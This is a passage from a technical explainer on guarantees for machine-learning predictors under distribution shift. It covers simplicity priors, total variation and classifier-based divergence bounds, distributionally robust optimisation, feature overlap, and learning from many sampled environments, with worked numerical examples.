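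A test on gene-expression data gave similar results. Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on unaltered cells and cells with one of those three genes knocked out. When the test cells had the same gene knocked out, anchor regression and a related method did best. As the share of test cells with a different knockout grew, the existing methods fell further behind the predictor that allowed for shifts in unknown directions. The theory did not guarantee this advantage, because the real data may not follow the linear model.

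### Does simplicity settle the choice?

One could reply that the competing worlds are not equally plausible. "Cat" is a simpler rule than "cat XOR pixel colour", and "green" is simpler than "grue", so a learner biased towards simple rules will select the correct one.

Aaronson and colleagues make this precise by counting the features a rule depends on. If the inputs are the type of gemstone and the date, "emeralds are green" depends on one feature and "emeralds are grue" on two. They prove that rules using few features carry over to a new environment if the relevant features have similar distributions there. The next section covers guarantees of this kind.

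A test on US census data used models trained on people in California to predict whether people in Texas earned more than $50,000. A model using about 100 of the 711 input columns was 86.8% accurate in Texas, while one using about 700 was 77.3% accurate. On held-out data from California, their accuracies were almost equal, at 87.5% and 87.6%. A preference for fewer features would therefore have helped choose between two models that held-out accuracy barely distinguished. But fewer features were not always better, since a model with eight columns was only 81.7% accurate in Texas.

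But the count depends on which features one starts from. Goodman answered the appeal to simplicity by imagining people whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter. "Green" is the complicated notion for them, since they must define it as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter". The same applies to the photographs. If the basic features are $z=x_1$ XOR $x_2$ and the pixel colour $x_2$, the unwanted rule is just $z$, while "cat" becomes $z$ XOR $x_2$. Aaronson and colleagues accept this dependence and assume that experience comes already divided into distinguished features.

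Choosing a small class of functions does not avoid the problem either. In the example with the numbers 0 to 18, Ebtekar and colleagues compare the functions $x$ and $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, both taken modulo 19. Both fit the three observations, but the second gives 9 at $x=0$, where the first gives 0. The first belongs to the class $a_1x+a_0$ and the second to the class $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$. Each class has 361 members, so class size gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

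**Solomonoff induction**, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the most general formal account of simplicity. It treats every computer program as a possible predictor, halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length, and predicts with the weighted mixture. Suppose a predictor's loss on each outcome is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that outcome. Then the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any single program by at most roughly that program's length in bits. This guarantee requires no i.i.d. assumption and holds on any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary.

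This guarantee applies to a learner that sees each correct answer before making its next prediction. If emeralds turned blue in 2030, such a learner would incur some bits of loss and then adapt. A predictor trained once and then used in a new environment receives no corrections, so the bound on total loss does not limit its error there. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, even to within a known margin of error, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a program will ever produce its next output.

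The length of a program depends on the programming language, just as the number of features depends on the choice of features. If the shortest program for "grue" is ten bits longer than the one for "green", the mixture favours "green" by about 1,000 to 1. In a language with "grue" built in, the odds can be reversed. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most the fixed length of a translator, and enough data can usually outweigh this difference. But no observation made before 2030 distinguishes "green" from "grue", so the choice of language determines which one the mixture favours. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can describe any prior distribution as a preference for simplicity, by giving short codes to whatever it makes probable.

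Past success does not justify a particular language without a further assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying their counting argument to whole learning problems. However many problems have been solved, every possible function is still the solution to the next one in equally many cases. They propose measuring length relative to all the information the learner already has. For example, the title *Hamlet* is enough to specify the whole text to someone who knows the play. They prove that another predictor can then do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. This is a reason to use such a method, but it does not guarantee low risk in a new environment.

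A preference for simple rules can also lead a learner to the wrong one. In the two-bit variant, both rules use one feature, so counting features does not distinguish them. With actual pictures, a program that checks whether a digit is red or green is much shorter than one that recognises its shape. A learner that prefers short programs and knows nothing else about digits will therefore choose the colour rule.

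## Guarantees from a single training environment: closeness and overlap

If there is only one training environment, or the data from several have been pooled, the simplest assumption is that the test distribution is close to the training distribution.

### Total variation distance

The **total variation distance** between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

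$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{A}|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Under the zero-one loss, the examples that a predictor gets wrong form an event, and the probability of this event is the predictor's risk. Therefore

$$|R^{\text{test}}(f)-R^{\text{train}}(f)|\le \mathrm{TV}(P^{\text{train}},P^{\text{test}}).$$

The same bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, because the distance also equals the largest difference between the two environments in the expected value of any function with values between 0 and 1. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) show this equality in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the methods discussed below.

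In the two-bit example with the training environments pooled, the colour bit is wrong 15% of the time in training and 90% in the test. Nothing else changes, so the distance is 0.75. For the colour rule, the bound is 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90, which equals its test risk. For the digit rule, the bound is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, although its test risk is still 0.25. Because the distance is the same for every predictor, the bound fails to distinguish a rule that the shift ruins from one that it does not affect.

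A sharper version compares only the features that the predictor uses. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) includes a short proof for a classifier on top of a representation $\Phi$, assuming that each label $y$ has the same probability $p_y$ in both environments. The risk then changes by at most

$$\sum_y p_y\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P^{\text{train}}(\Phi(X)\mid y),\,P^{\text{test}}(\Phi(X)\mid y)\big).$$

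If the representation is the digit bit, this sum is 0, so the digit rule has the same risk in both environments. If it is the colour bit, the sum is 0.75. The sum is exact for both rules. However, calculating it requires labelled test examples, because it compares the environments one label at a time.

### A bound based on what classifiers can detect

Unlabelled test inputs are often easier to obtain than labelled examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore looked for a bound that uses them as far as possible. They objected to the total variation distance between the input distributions because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions, and because it takes into account every possible event, including many unrelated to the errors of predictors in the class $\mathcal{F}$.

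Their alternative considers only regions where two predictors in the class disagree. For binary labels, this **classifier-based divergence** is

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}=2\sup_{f,g\in\mathcal{F}}\Big|\Pr_{\text{train}}[f(X)\ne g(X)]-\Pr_{\text{test}}[f(X)\ne g(X)]\Big|.$$

The **best joint error** is the lowest sum of training and test risk that any single predictor in the class achieves:

$$\lambda=\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\big[R^{\text{train}}(g)+R^{\text{test}}(g)\big].$$

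Every $f$ in the class then satisfies

$$R^{\text{test}}(f)\le R^{\text{train}}(f)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{F}}+\lambda.$$

The proof has three steps. Let $g^*$ be the predictor with the lowest joint error. In the two-bit example, with all 16 rules allowed, $g^*$ is the digit rule. The numbers below are for the colour rule $f$.

1. If $f$ gets a test example wrong, then either $g^*$ gets it wrong too or the two disagree. The test risk of $f$ is therefore at most the test risk of $g^*$ plus the probability that they disagree in the test environment: 0.90 ≤ 0.25 + 0.70.
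2. By definition, the probability of disagreement changes by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{F}}$ between the environments. Here the change is exactly that large: 0.70 = 0.325 + 0.375.
3. If $f$ and $g^*$ disagree on a training example, one of them is wrong. The probability of disagreement in training is therefore at most the sum of their training risks: 0.325 ≤ 0.15 + 0.25.

Together, the steps give a bound of 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.025, which is true but uninformative because no risk exceeds 1. The bound for the digit rule is even higher, at 1.125. The digit rule never disagrees with itself, so it doesn't need the second and third steps, but the bound adds the full divergence and the full joint error for every predictor.

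We can estimate the divergence using only unlabelled inputs from both environments, by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The more errors the best such classifier makes, the smaller the divergence. In the two-bit example, the best classifier guesses "test" when the bits disagree and "training" when they agree. It is wrong on 32.5% of the training inputs and 30% of the test inputs, so half the divergence is 1 − 0.325 − 0.30 = 0.375. In larger problems, finding the best classifier is usually computationally intractable, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by minimising a smoother loss.

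The estimate also has a sampling error. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each environment and a class of VC dimension $h$, Ben-David and colleagues add

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2h\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

to the bound, which then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For linear rules on ten measurements and $\delta=0.05$, this term is about 0.60 with 10,000 inputs from each environment and 0.07 with a million.

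Estimating $\lambda$, by contrast, requires labelled test data, as Feng and Tian (2024) point out in *Lecture 2*, from a short course on transfer learning. Ben-David and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is small, which is reasonable if a single rule should work in both environments, as when two people largely agree on which emails are spam. But in the two-bit example $\lambda$ is 0.5, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal this.

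Ignoring $\lambda$ can increase the test error. Many domain adaptation methods seek a representation in which the training and test inputs look alike and the training error stays low, which reduces the first two terms of the bound. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this fails completely. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and 0 below. The test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and 0 above. The rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5, otherwise 0" is perfect in both environments, so $\lambda=0$.

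Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every test input. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But the label is now 1 in the upper half for training inputs and in the lower half for test inputs. Any rule that uses this representation is right in one environment exactly where it is wrong in the other, so its two risks add up to 1. A rule that fits the training data perfectly is therefore wrong on every test example. The bound still holds because $\lambda$ has risen from 0 to 1, but the learner cannot detect this increase.

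With a few labelled test examples, a learner can avoid doing much worse than it would without the training environment. In a procedure described by Feng and Tian, the learner estimates the divergence and $\lambda$ and pools all the data if their sum is small compared with the sampling error of the labelled test examples. Otherwise it trains on the test examples alone. Up to a constant factor, its excess error is then no larger than that of training on the test examples alone. In the two-bit example, the divergence and $\lambda$ contribute 0.875 to the bound, so the learner would discard the training data once it had enough test labels.

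### The worst case within a ball

The bounds above assess a predictor after training. **Distributionally robust optimisation** (DRO) instead uses an assumption about closeness to choose the predictor. It minimises the largest risk over a set of distributions, usually a ball around the training distribution:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P^{\text{train}})\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

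Here $D$ measures the discrepancy between two distributions and $r$ is the radius of the ball. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. Much later, researchers began to use balls, partly because very different distributions can have the same mean and variance.

If the test distribution lies in the ball, then by definition the test risk is at most the worst-case risk that training minimised. There is no guarantee for test distributions outside the ball. The ball serves as the environment set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$, and the choice of $D$ and $r$ determines what it contains. In practice, the ball is centred on the empirical distribution of the training sample, because the training distribution is unknown.

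One common family of balls uses **$\varphi$-divergences** (also called $f$-divergences), which average a convex function of the ratio between two probabilities:

$$D_\varphi(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\varphi(q/p)\big],\qquad \varphi(1)=0.$$

The total variation distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the $\chi^2$-divergence, for which $\varphi(t)=(t-1)^2$, are all of this kind. Minimising the worst case over such a ball is like playing against an opponent who can reweight the training examples within a limit. For the last two divergences, the ball excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an event with probability zero in training. Around a finite sample, it contains only reweighted versions of that sample. If all the training photographs have a red corner pixel, the ball contains no distribution in which some have a yellow one, however large the radius.

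*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) shows another limitation of minimising the worst-case risk over a $\varphi$-divergence ball. Under the zero-one loss, the worst-case risk ranks predictors in the same order as their ordinary training risk, except that predictors whose worst-case risk has reached 1 are tied. Within the ball, weight can move from any correctly labelled example to any wrongly labelled one, so the worst-case risk depends only on how much of the training distribution the predictor gets wrong, not on which examples those are.

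For a $\chi^2$-divergence ball of radius $r$, the worst-case risk of a predictor with training risk $p$ is $p+\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}$, up to a maximum of 1. At a radius of 0.5, the worst-case risk is 0.40 for the colour rule and 0.56 for the digit rule. The test environment is about 4.4 away, and at that radius the worst-case risks are 0.90 and 1. DRO therefore chooses the colour rule whether or not the ball includes the environment in which colour fails.

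In practice, training uses a smooth loss instead of the zero-one loss. Hu and colleagues show that, for binary classification with such a loss, a solution of DRO on a sample also solves ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily and is more sensitive to outliers. In their experiments with a Kullback–Leibler ball, DRO had a higher average error on ordinary test data than ERM on all eight datasets, by 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points. Because of the ranking result, a higher ordinary error also means a higher worst-case error over the ball.

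Their remedy is to restrict the opponent. The user divides the training examples into groups, and the opponent may change the weights of the groups but not the weights within them. (The next section covers the related method of minimising the largest risk over several training environments.) For a small $\chi^2$ radius $r$, the worst-case risk is then

$$R^{\text{train}}(f)+\sqrt{r}\times\text{(standard deviation of the group risks)}.$$

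In the two-bit example, suppose the user groups the examples by whether the colour matches the label. The colour rule has a risk of 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.36 across the groups. The digit rule has a risk of 0.25 in both, so reweighting the groups does not affect it. DRO selects the digit rule once the radius exceeds about 0.08. But to choose this grouping, the user has to suspect in advance that colour's reliability might change.

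On real data, the restriction reduced the error it was designed to reduce, which is the worst-case error over changes in the group weights. On the Adult census dataset, with groups defined by the label, this error was 30.4% for both ERM and unrestricted DRO, and 19.1% for restricted DRO. The ordinary error was higher for restricted DRO (18.7%) than for ERM (15.3%).

Another family of balls is defined by how far examples move. The **Wasserstein distance** between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Arjovsky considers it a good fit for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. If no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the test distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution, even if none of the altered inputs occurred in training. The distance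 is a poor fit for cows on beaches, because the pixels of a beach are very different from those of a pasture.

More generally, one can set the cost of each kind of change. The table shows how much this choice matters in the two-bit example. The last column gives the lowest worst-case risk that any of the 16 rules achieves. Each ball has a radius of 0.75, which is just large enough to include the test environment.

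| Ball | Follow the colour | Follow the digit | Best of the 16 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 (colour) |
| Flipping either bit costs 1, labels fixed | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 (constant answer) |
| Flipping the colour costs 1, labels and digit fixed | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 (digit) |

With the second ball, the opponent can make both bits useless, so the safest choice is to ignore the input. With the third, DRO finds the digit rule, but only because the cost already allows only the colour to change.

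The radius raises a similar problem. With the third ball, the colour rule has a worst-case risk of $0.15+r$, so DRO keeps it for any radius below 0.10. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls the size of the set critical and lists several ways to choose it from data, including bootstrap procedures, validation and concentration inequalities, which can be too conservative. These methods help decide how far the training sample might be from the distribution that produced it. That distance shrinks as the sample grows, so the radius can shrink too. Hu and colleagues keep the radius fixed because they aim to withstand an actual change between training and test, and the size of that change cannot be learned from the training data.

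### Overlap on the features that matter

All the distances above can be large because of a change irrelevant to the task. Aaronson and colleagues raise this objection to Ben-David and colleagues' bound. In their example of the red and yellow corner pixel, a class that includes rules using the pixel can separate the two environments perfectly, so half the divergence is 1, the largest possible value.

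Their alternative starts from the ratio between an event's probabilities in the two environments. For a tolerable error $\varepsilon$, the **event ratio** is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\inf_{E:\,P^{\text{test}}(E)\ge\varepsilon}\frac{P^{\text{train}}(E)}{P^{\text{test}}(E)},$$

where the events $E$ are sets of inputs. If the ratio is 0.1, anything that happens at least $\varepsilon$ of the time in the test environment is at least a tenth as common in training. Suppose that some rule in the class is perfect in both environments. Any rule with a test error of at least $\varepsilon$ then has a training error of at least $\varepsilon\rho(\varepsilon)$, so a large enough training sample will expose it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in the class that makes no mistakes on the training sample has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$ if the number of examples is at least

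$$n\ge\frac{C\,h}{\varepsilon\rho}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon\rho},$$

where $h$ is the VC dimension and $C$ is a constant. This is the usual i.i.d. result with $\varepsilon\rho$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

To compare the event ratio with a distance, suppose that children make up 1% of patients in the training data and 50% in the test data, and that nothing else about children or adults changes. The total variation distance is 0.49, so the bound based on it allows a model with a perfect training score to have a test error of 49%, however much data there is. The event ratio is 0.02, which means that the learner needs roughly 50 times as many examples as it would without the shift, but with enough examples its test error can be made as low as required.

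If the test environment contains inputs that never occur in training, the event ratio can be zero, as it is in the pixel example. Aaronson and colleagues therefore apply it only to some of the features. They consider **sparse** rules, which use at most $k$ of the $d$ available features. Let $f$ be the true rule, $g$ the learned rule, and $A$ the set of features that at least one of them uses. If the event ratio for the features in $A$ is at least $r$, then

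$$n\ge C\,\frac{h_k+k\ln d}{r\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta r\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough, where $h_k$ is the VC dimension of the rules on a fixed choice of $k$ features. The other features can change in any way. The term $k\ln d$ is the cost of not knowing which features matter. It grows slowly, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

The set $A$ must include the features of both the learned rule and the true one. In the earlier XOR example, the rule that combines "cat" with the pixel colour also fits every training photograph. For that rule, $A$ includes the pixel, so the event ratio is zero and there is no guarantee. For the rule "cat", $A$ contains only the features that identify cats, and the guarantee applies. The theorem covers all sparse rules that fit the training data, but it guarantees each one only in test environments that overlap with training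 on that rule's features.

The overlap must also hold for the features in $A$ jointly. In the earlier variant of the two-bit example, both bits always equal the label in training, and the colour is always reversed in the test. Each bit is +1 half of the time in both environments, so neither bit's individual distribution changes. But the bits always agree in training and never agree in the test, so the event ratio for the pair is zero. The colour rule therefore has no guarantee, while the digit rule, for which $A$ is the digit alone, has one.

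Most real problems have no perfect rule. For these, Aaronson and colleagues prove an **agnostic** version, which makes no assumption about how the labels arise. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest training risk of any sparse rule and $\lambda$ the best joint error as before. $A$ now contains the features of the learned rule and of the rule with the best joint error. A rule that minimises the training error then satisfies

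$$R^{\text{test}}(g)\le\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\varepsilon$$

with high probability. The number of examples needed now grows with $1/(r\varepsilon)^2$ instead of $1/(r\varepsilon)$.

In the original two-bit example, this bound is no better than the earlier ones. ERM selects the colour rule and the digit rule has the best joint error, so $A$ contains both bits. The overlap is fairly good, since the bits disagree on 32.5% of the training inputs and 70% of the test inputs, an event ratio of 0.46. But $(0.15+0.5)/0.46$ is about 1.4, which exceeds the largest possible error, 1. Good overlap doesn't prevent this because it only limits how much the inputs can change, and a change in the relation between inputs and labels enters through $\lambda$.

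A rule can use many columns of the data and still be simple, for example if it depends on one weighted sum of all the measurements. Aaronson and colleagues extend their results to rules that depend on a few such sums, which covers inputs that the first layer of a neural network has mixed together. The training and test distributions must then overlap on these sums. However, even for simple rules of this kind, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $d$ instead of $\ln d$.

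### The census experiment

In the census experiment from the previous section, Aaronson and colleagues also roughly tested their explanation for why using fewer columns helped in Texas. They fitted logistic regressions with 17 strengths of a penalty that sets many weights to zero, using 2024 census survey data on 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. They then measured the total variation distance between the two states for each column.

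Accuracy in Texas stopped improving at around 100 columns, where the largest distance between the states on any column in use also rose sharply. This fits the theory, since the larger models had begun to use features that differ more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues present the link only as an association. They compared columns one at a time, while the theorem requires joint overlap, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

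Their detailed results also suggest that the number of columns is only part of the explanation. Accuracy in Texas fell slowly at first, from 86.8% with about 100 columns to 85.4% with about 600, and then dropped to 79.0% with 701. With a penalty 20 times weaker, the next model used 702 columns, almost the same ones, but its accuracy was only 77.3%. This further loss probably came from the size of the weights, which the theorem does not take into account.

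### Which assumptions can one check?

The guarantees differ in what someone can verify before using a predictor in the new environment.

| Assumption | What unlabelled test inputs can show | What remains unknown without test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small total variation distance between the joint distributions | That the distance is large, if the inputs differ clearly | Whether it is small |
| Small classifier-based divergence and small $\lambda$ | The divergence, given enough inputs | $\lambda$ |
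| Test distribution inside a chosen ball | In some cases, that it lies outside | Whether it lies inside |
| Overlap on the features of the learned rule and the best joint rule | The overlap on the learned rule's features, if there are few | The best joint rule's features, and $\lambda$ |

In domain generalisation there are no test inputs either, so none of these assumptions can be checked in advance. But the training data do show which features a sparse rule uses, and someone who knows the intended setting can judge whether those features are likely to change. This is easier than judging the distance between two distributions of whole photographs.

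Even unlabelled test inputs can warn that the environment has changed. In the two-bit variant, the bits never disagree in training, so a single test input on which they disagree shows that the environment has changed, but not which bit is still reliable.

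## Guarantees from several environments drawn from a common source

With data from several environments, one can make an assumption about how the test environment arises instead of how close it is to the training data. Suppose that the training environments $e_1,\dots,e_N$ and the test environment are drawn independently from the same meta-distribution $Q$, which the learner does not need to know. The environments are then i.i.d., as individual examples are in the standard setting.

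For a predictor fixed in advance, the risks $R^{e_1}(f),\dots,R^{e_N}(f)$ are then independent, and each has the mean risk $\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[R^e(f)]$ as its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality applies as before, but with the number of environments in place of the number of examples. With 95% probability, the average of the training risks is within 0.14 of the mean risk for 100 environments and within 0.43 for ten. For two environments, as in the original two-bit example, the margin is 0.96, so the guarantee is almost vacuous.

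Blanchard and colleagues credit the idea of a distribution over learning tasks to a 2000 paper by Baxter. Confusingly, Baxter used the word "environment" for the distribution itself.

### Two sample sizes

The amount of data now has two parts, the number of environments $N$ and the number of examples $n$ from each. Take the version of the two-bit example in which 5% of environments are reversed and the colour rule has a mean risk of 0.1875. If we estimate this mean by the rule's error rate on $n$ examples from each of $N$ random environments, the variance of the estimate is

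$$\frac{0.0267}{N}+\frac{0.1256}{Nn}.$$

The first term comes from the differences between environments and the second from the randomness of examples within them.

| Environments | Examples from each | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.006 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.052 |

The first three rows all use 10,000 examples. With ten environments, increasing the number of examples per environment from 1,000 to unlimited makes almost no difference.

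The learner still needs enough examples from each environment to compare predictors there. Tsibulsky and colleagues show that if $m$ environments would be enough with unlimited data in each, the learner also needs the usual i.i.d. sample size in each one, with the allowed probability of failure divided by $2m$. Since that sample size grows only logarithmically as the allowed probability shrinks, having many environments adds little to the number of examples needed from each. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) also derives a sample size per environment that varies with the number of training environments, but does not test it in experiments.

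### A guarantee for the mean risk

In 2011, Blanchard and colleagues proved a bound that contains both sample sizes. Their predictor, as in the earlier blood-cell application, also uses the unlabelled sample that each example comes from. It belongs to a class of functions built from a kernel, which is a measure of similarity, and the bound limits the size of these functions. For a Gaussian-type kernel on the samples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average training loss of every function in the class differs from its mean risk by at most

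$$A\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+B\,\frac{1+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt N}.$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ depend on the loss, the kernels and the size limit, but not on $Q$. The first term arises because $n$ inputs only approximate an environment's input distribution. The second arises because the learner has seen only $N$ environments, and more examples from the same environments do not reduce it.

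Blanchard and colleagues also proved that their method is consistent. As $N$ and $n$ grow, with $N$ growing no faster than some power of $n$, its mean risk approaches the lowest that any function of the input and the environment's input distribution can achieve. They did not need to assume any resemblance between the environments beyond their common source.

In the extended version from 2021, Blanchard and colleagues treat each whole dataset as one random draw and measure the expected loss on another dataset generated in the same way. The bound then shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ in the number $N$ of datasets, whatever their size, and the examples within a dataset need not be independent. Small datasets can still make predictions worse, because they give the predictor less information about the environment.

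The two-bit example shows how much this information can reduce risk. If the colour is wrong with probability $c$, the bits disagree on a share $0.25+0.5c$ of the inputs. That share is 32.5% in an ordinary environment and 70% in a reversed one, so a moderately large unlabelled sample is enough to tell which kind it is. A learner trained on both kinds can predict the colour bit in ordinary environments and its opposite in reversed ones. Its mean risk is 0.1475, compared with 0.1875 for the colour rule, which is the best rule that ignores the sample.

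This works when the input distribution determines the relation between input and label. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best such predictor is then optimal in almost every environment, even without labels from that environment. In the worst case, the input distribution provides no information about the relation, and their approach does no better than pooling.

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* points out that treating the pooled data as a single environment with $Nn$ examples generally makes the 2011 bound larger, and concludes that keeping the datasets separate is better. But a larger upper bound does not prove a larger error, and in the experiment on blood cells, pooling did almost as well.

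### Low risk in nearly every environment

A low mean risk is a weaker guarantee than a low risk in nearly every environment. A predictor with a mean risk of 0.25 may be perfect in three quarters of environments and always wrong in the rest. In general, if the mean risk is $m$, the risk can exceed $\tau$ in almost a fraction $m/\tau$ of environments. With $\tau=0.3$, that is up to about 83% of environments for $m=0.25$ and 3% for $m=0.01$, so the distinction matters most when even good predictors make many mistakes.

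Dwork and colleagues therefore set a different goal. Given a tolerable risk $\tau$ and a small share $\gamma$, the learner should find a predictor with

$$\Pr_{e\sim Q}\big[R^e(f)>\tau\big]\le\gamma.$$

They are motivated by medical research that is done at a few leading hospitals but should also serve patients in remote communities. They assume that some predictor in the class has a risk somewhat below $\tau$ in every environment, and they assume nothing else about how the environments relate. They ask how many environments the learner has to sample.

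ERM on the pooled data can fail at this task however many environments it sees. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one predictor has a risk of 0.3 everywhere, and another has a risk of 0 in half the environments and 0.5 in the other half. ERM selects the second, because its average is 0.25. They instead use **min-max ERM**, which estimates each predictor's risk separately in every training environment and selects the predictor whose largest estimate is lowest:

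$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{i\le N}\hat R^{e_i}(f).$$

Group DRO also minimises this objective. In the two-bit example with 5% reversed environments, min-max ERM chooses the digit rule if the training set includes at least one reversed environment and enough examples from each environment. The chance that the training set includes no reversed environment is 60% with ten random environments and 8% with 50.

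### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues define the **domain shattering dimension**, a counterpart of the VC dimension for environments. For a margin $\alpha$, a class **shatters** a set of environments if, for every subset, some predictor has a risk below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment in the subset and above $\tau$ in every other environment in the set. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

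The 16 rules of the two-bit example are a small enough class to calculate it. Let $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.04$, so that a risk is "low" if it is below 0.26 and "high" if it is above 0.3. The colour may have any error rate in the family of environments, while the digit is always wrong 25% of the time. The rules shatter the two environments with colour errors of 10% and 90%:

| Low risk required in | Rule | Risk at 10% colour error | Risk at 90% colour error |
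|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Follow the digit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The first only | Follow the colour | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The second only | Opposite of the colour | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Neither | Opposite of the digit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

No three environments can be shattered, because each rule's risk is linear in the colour's error rate and so can't be low at the two extreme rates and high at the one between them. The dimension is 2, although the VC dimension of the 16 rules is 4.

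The dimension also depends on the family of environments. If the colour's error rate always lies between 10% and 20%, each rule's risk is either at most 0.25 in every environment or above 0.4 in every environment. No rule is good in one environment and bad in another, so the dimension is 1.

In general, the dimension is small when the environments are similar. The distance between two environments is the largest difference between a predictor's risks in the two, over all predictors whose risk is at most $\tau$ in at least one of them. Dwork and colleagues prove that if every environment lies within $\alpha/2$ of one of $K$ reference environments, the dimension is at most $K$. Two environments close to the same reference cannot both belong to a shattered set, because no predictor has a low risk in one and a high risk in the other. The closeness assumptions of the previous section are thus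 a special case in which a few environments are enough.

### How many environments are enough

Let $d$ be the domain shattering dimension, and suppose that the estimated risks are all within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. If some predictor $f^*$ has a risk of at most $\tau-\alpha-2\varepsilon$ in every environment, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the predictor chosen by min-max ERM exceeds the risk $\tau$ in at most a share

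$$C\,\frac{d\,(\ln N)^2+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

of environments, where $C$ is a constant. Apart from logarithms, the learner therefore needs a number of environments proportional to $d/\gamma$. The argument of Dwork and colleagues has three steps:

1. Min-max ERM's largest estimated risk is no higher than that of $f^*$. Each estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$, so the chosen predictor's true risk is below $\tau-\alpha$ in every training environment.
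2. Treat each predictor as a function on environments, with the value 0 where its risk is below $\tau-\alpha$, 1 where it is above $\tau$, and no value in between. The VC dimension of these functions is $d$.
3. A uniform convergence result for such partly defined functions shows that, with high probability, any function that equals 0 in all the sampled environments equals 1 in only a small share of the others.

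For a finite class, a counting argument replaces the third step. A rule whose risk exceeds 0.3 in more than 5% of environments has less than a $0.95^N$ chance of staying at or below 0.3 in all $N$ sampled ones. In the two-bit example, which has 16 rules, $N=113$ random environments are enough to bring the chance that any such rule does so below 5%, if the learner can measure the risks in each environment accurately.

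No algorithm can do much better in general. Dwork and colleagues prove that for $N$ environments the share of failures is at least of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/N$, unless this exceeds a constant. The upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of about $(\ln N)^2$, but the lower bound is for a slightly stricter target than $\tau$, about 0.27 instead of 0.30 in the example above.

The lower bound also requires adding a few environments to the family. Without them, the bound can fail when the environments have no inputs in common. A learner that knows the family can then sometimes combine the best answers for each environment into one predictor without seeing any data, however large $d$ is. The added environments have partly reversed labels, so the learner has to find out which version of each environment occurs.

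The domain shattering dimension is at most of order $h\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $h$ is the VC dimension. Any class that is learnable from i.i.d. examples is therefore also learnable from randomly drawn environments in this sense, provided it contains a predictor that is good in all of them. Dwork and colleagues also show that the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is sometimes necessary. Threshold rules on a line have VC dimension 1, but if the labels alternate along the line, the risk rises and falls slightly as the threshold moves. With a small enough margin, these changes count as success and failure. In their construction, the rules shatter four environments at a margin of 0.01 and seven at 0.001.

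The margin probably also explains why this result differs from the earlier one by Tsibulsky and colleagues, in which uniform convergence over environments fails for linear predictors with two or more inputs. They use a sharp boundary between success and failure, which corresponds to a margin of zero.

The dimension is hard to compute in practice, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, so a model builder cannot easily use it to decide how many hospitals to sample. They also leave open whether unlabelled data from the test environment, as used in the method for blood cells, would reduce that number.

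### Decisions with two layers of randomness

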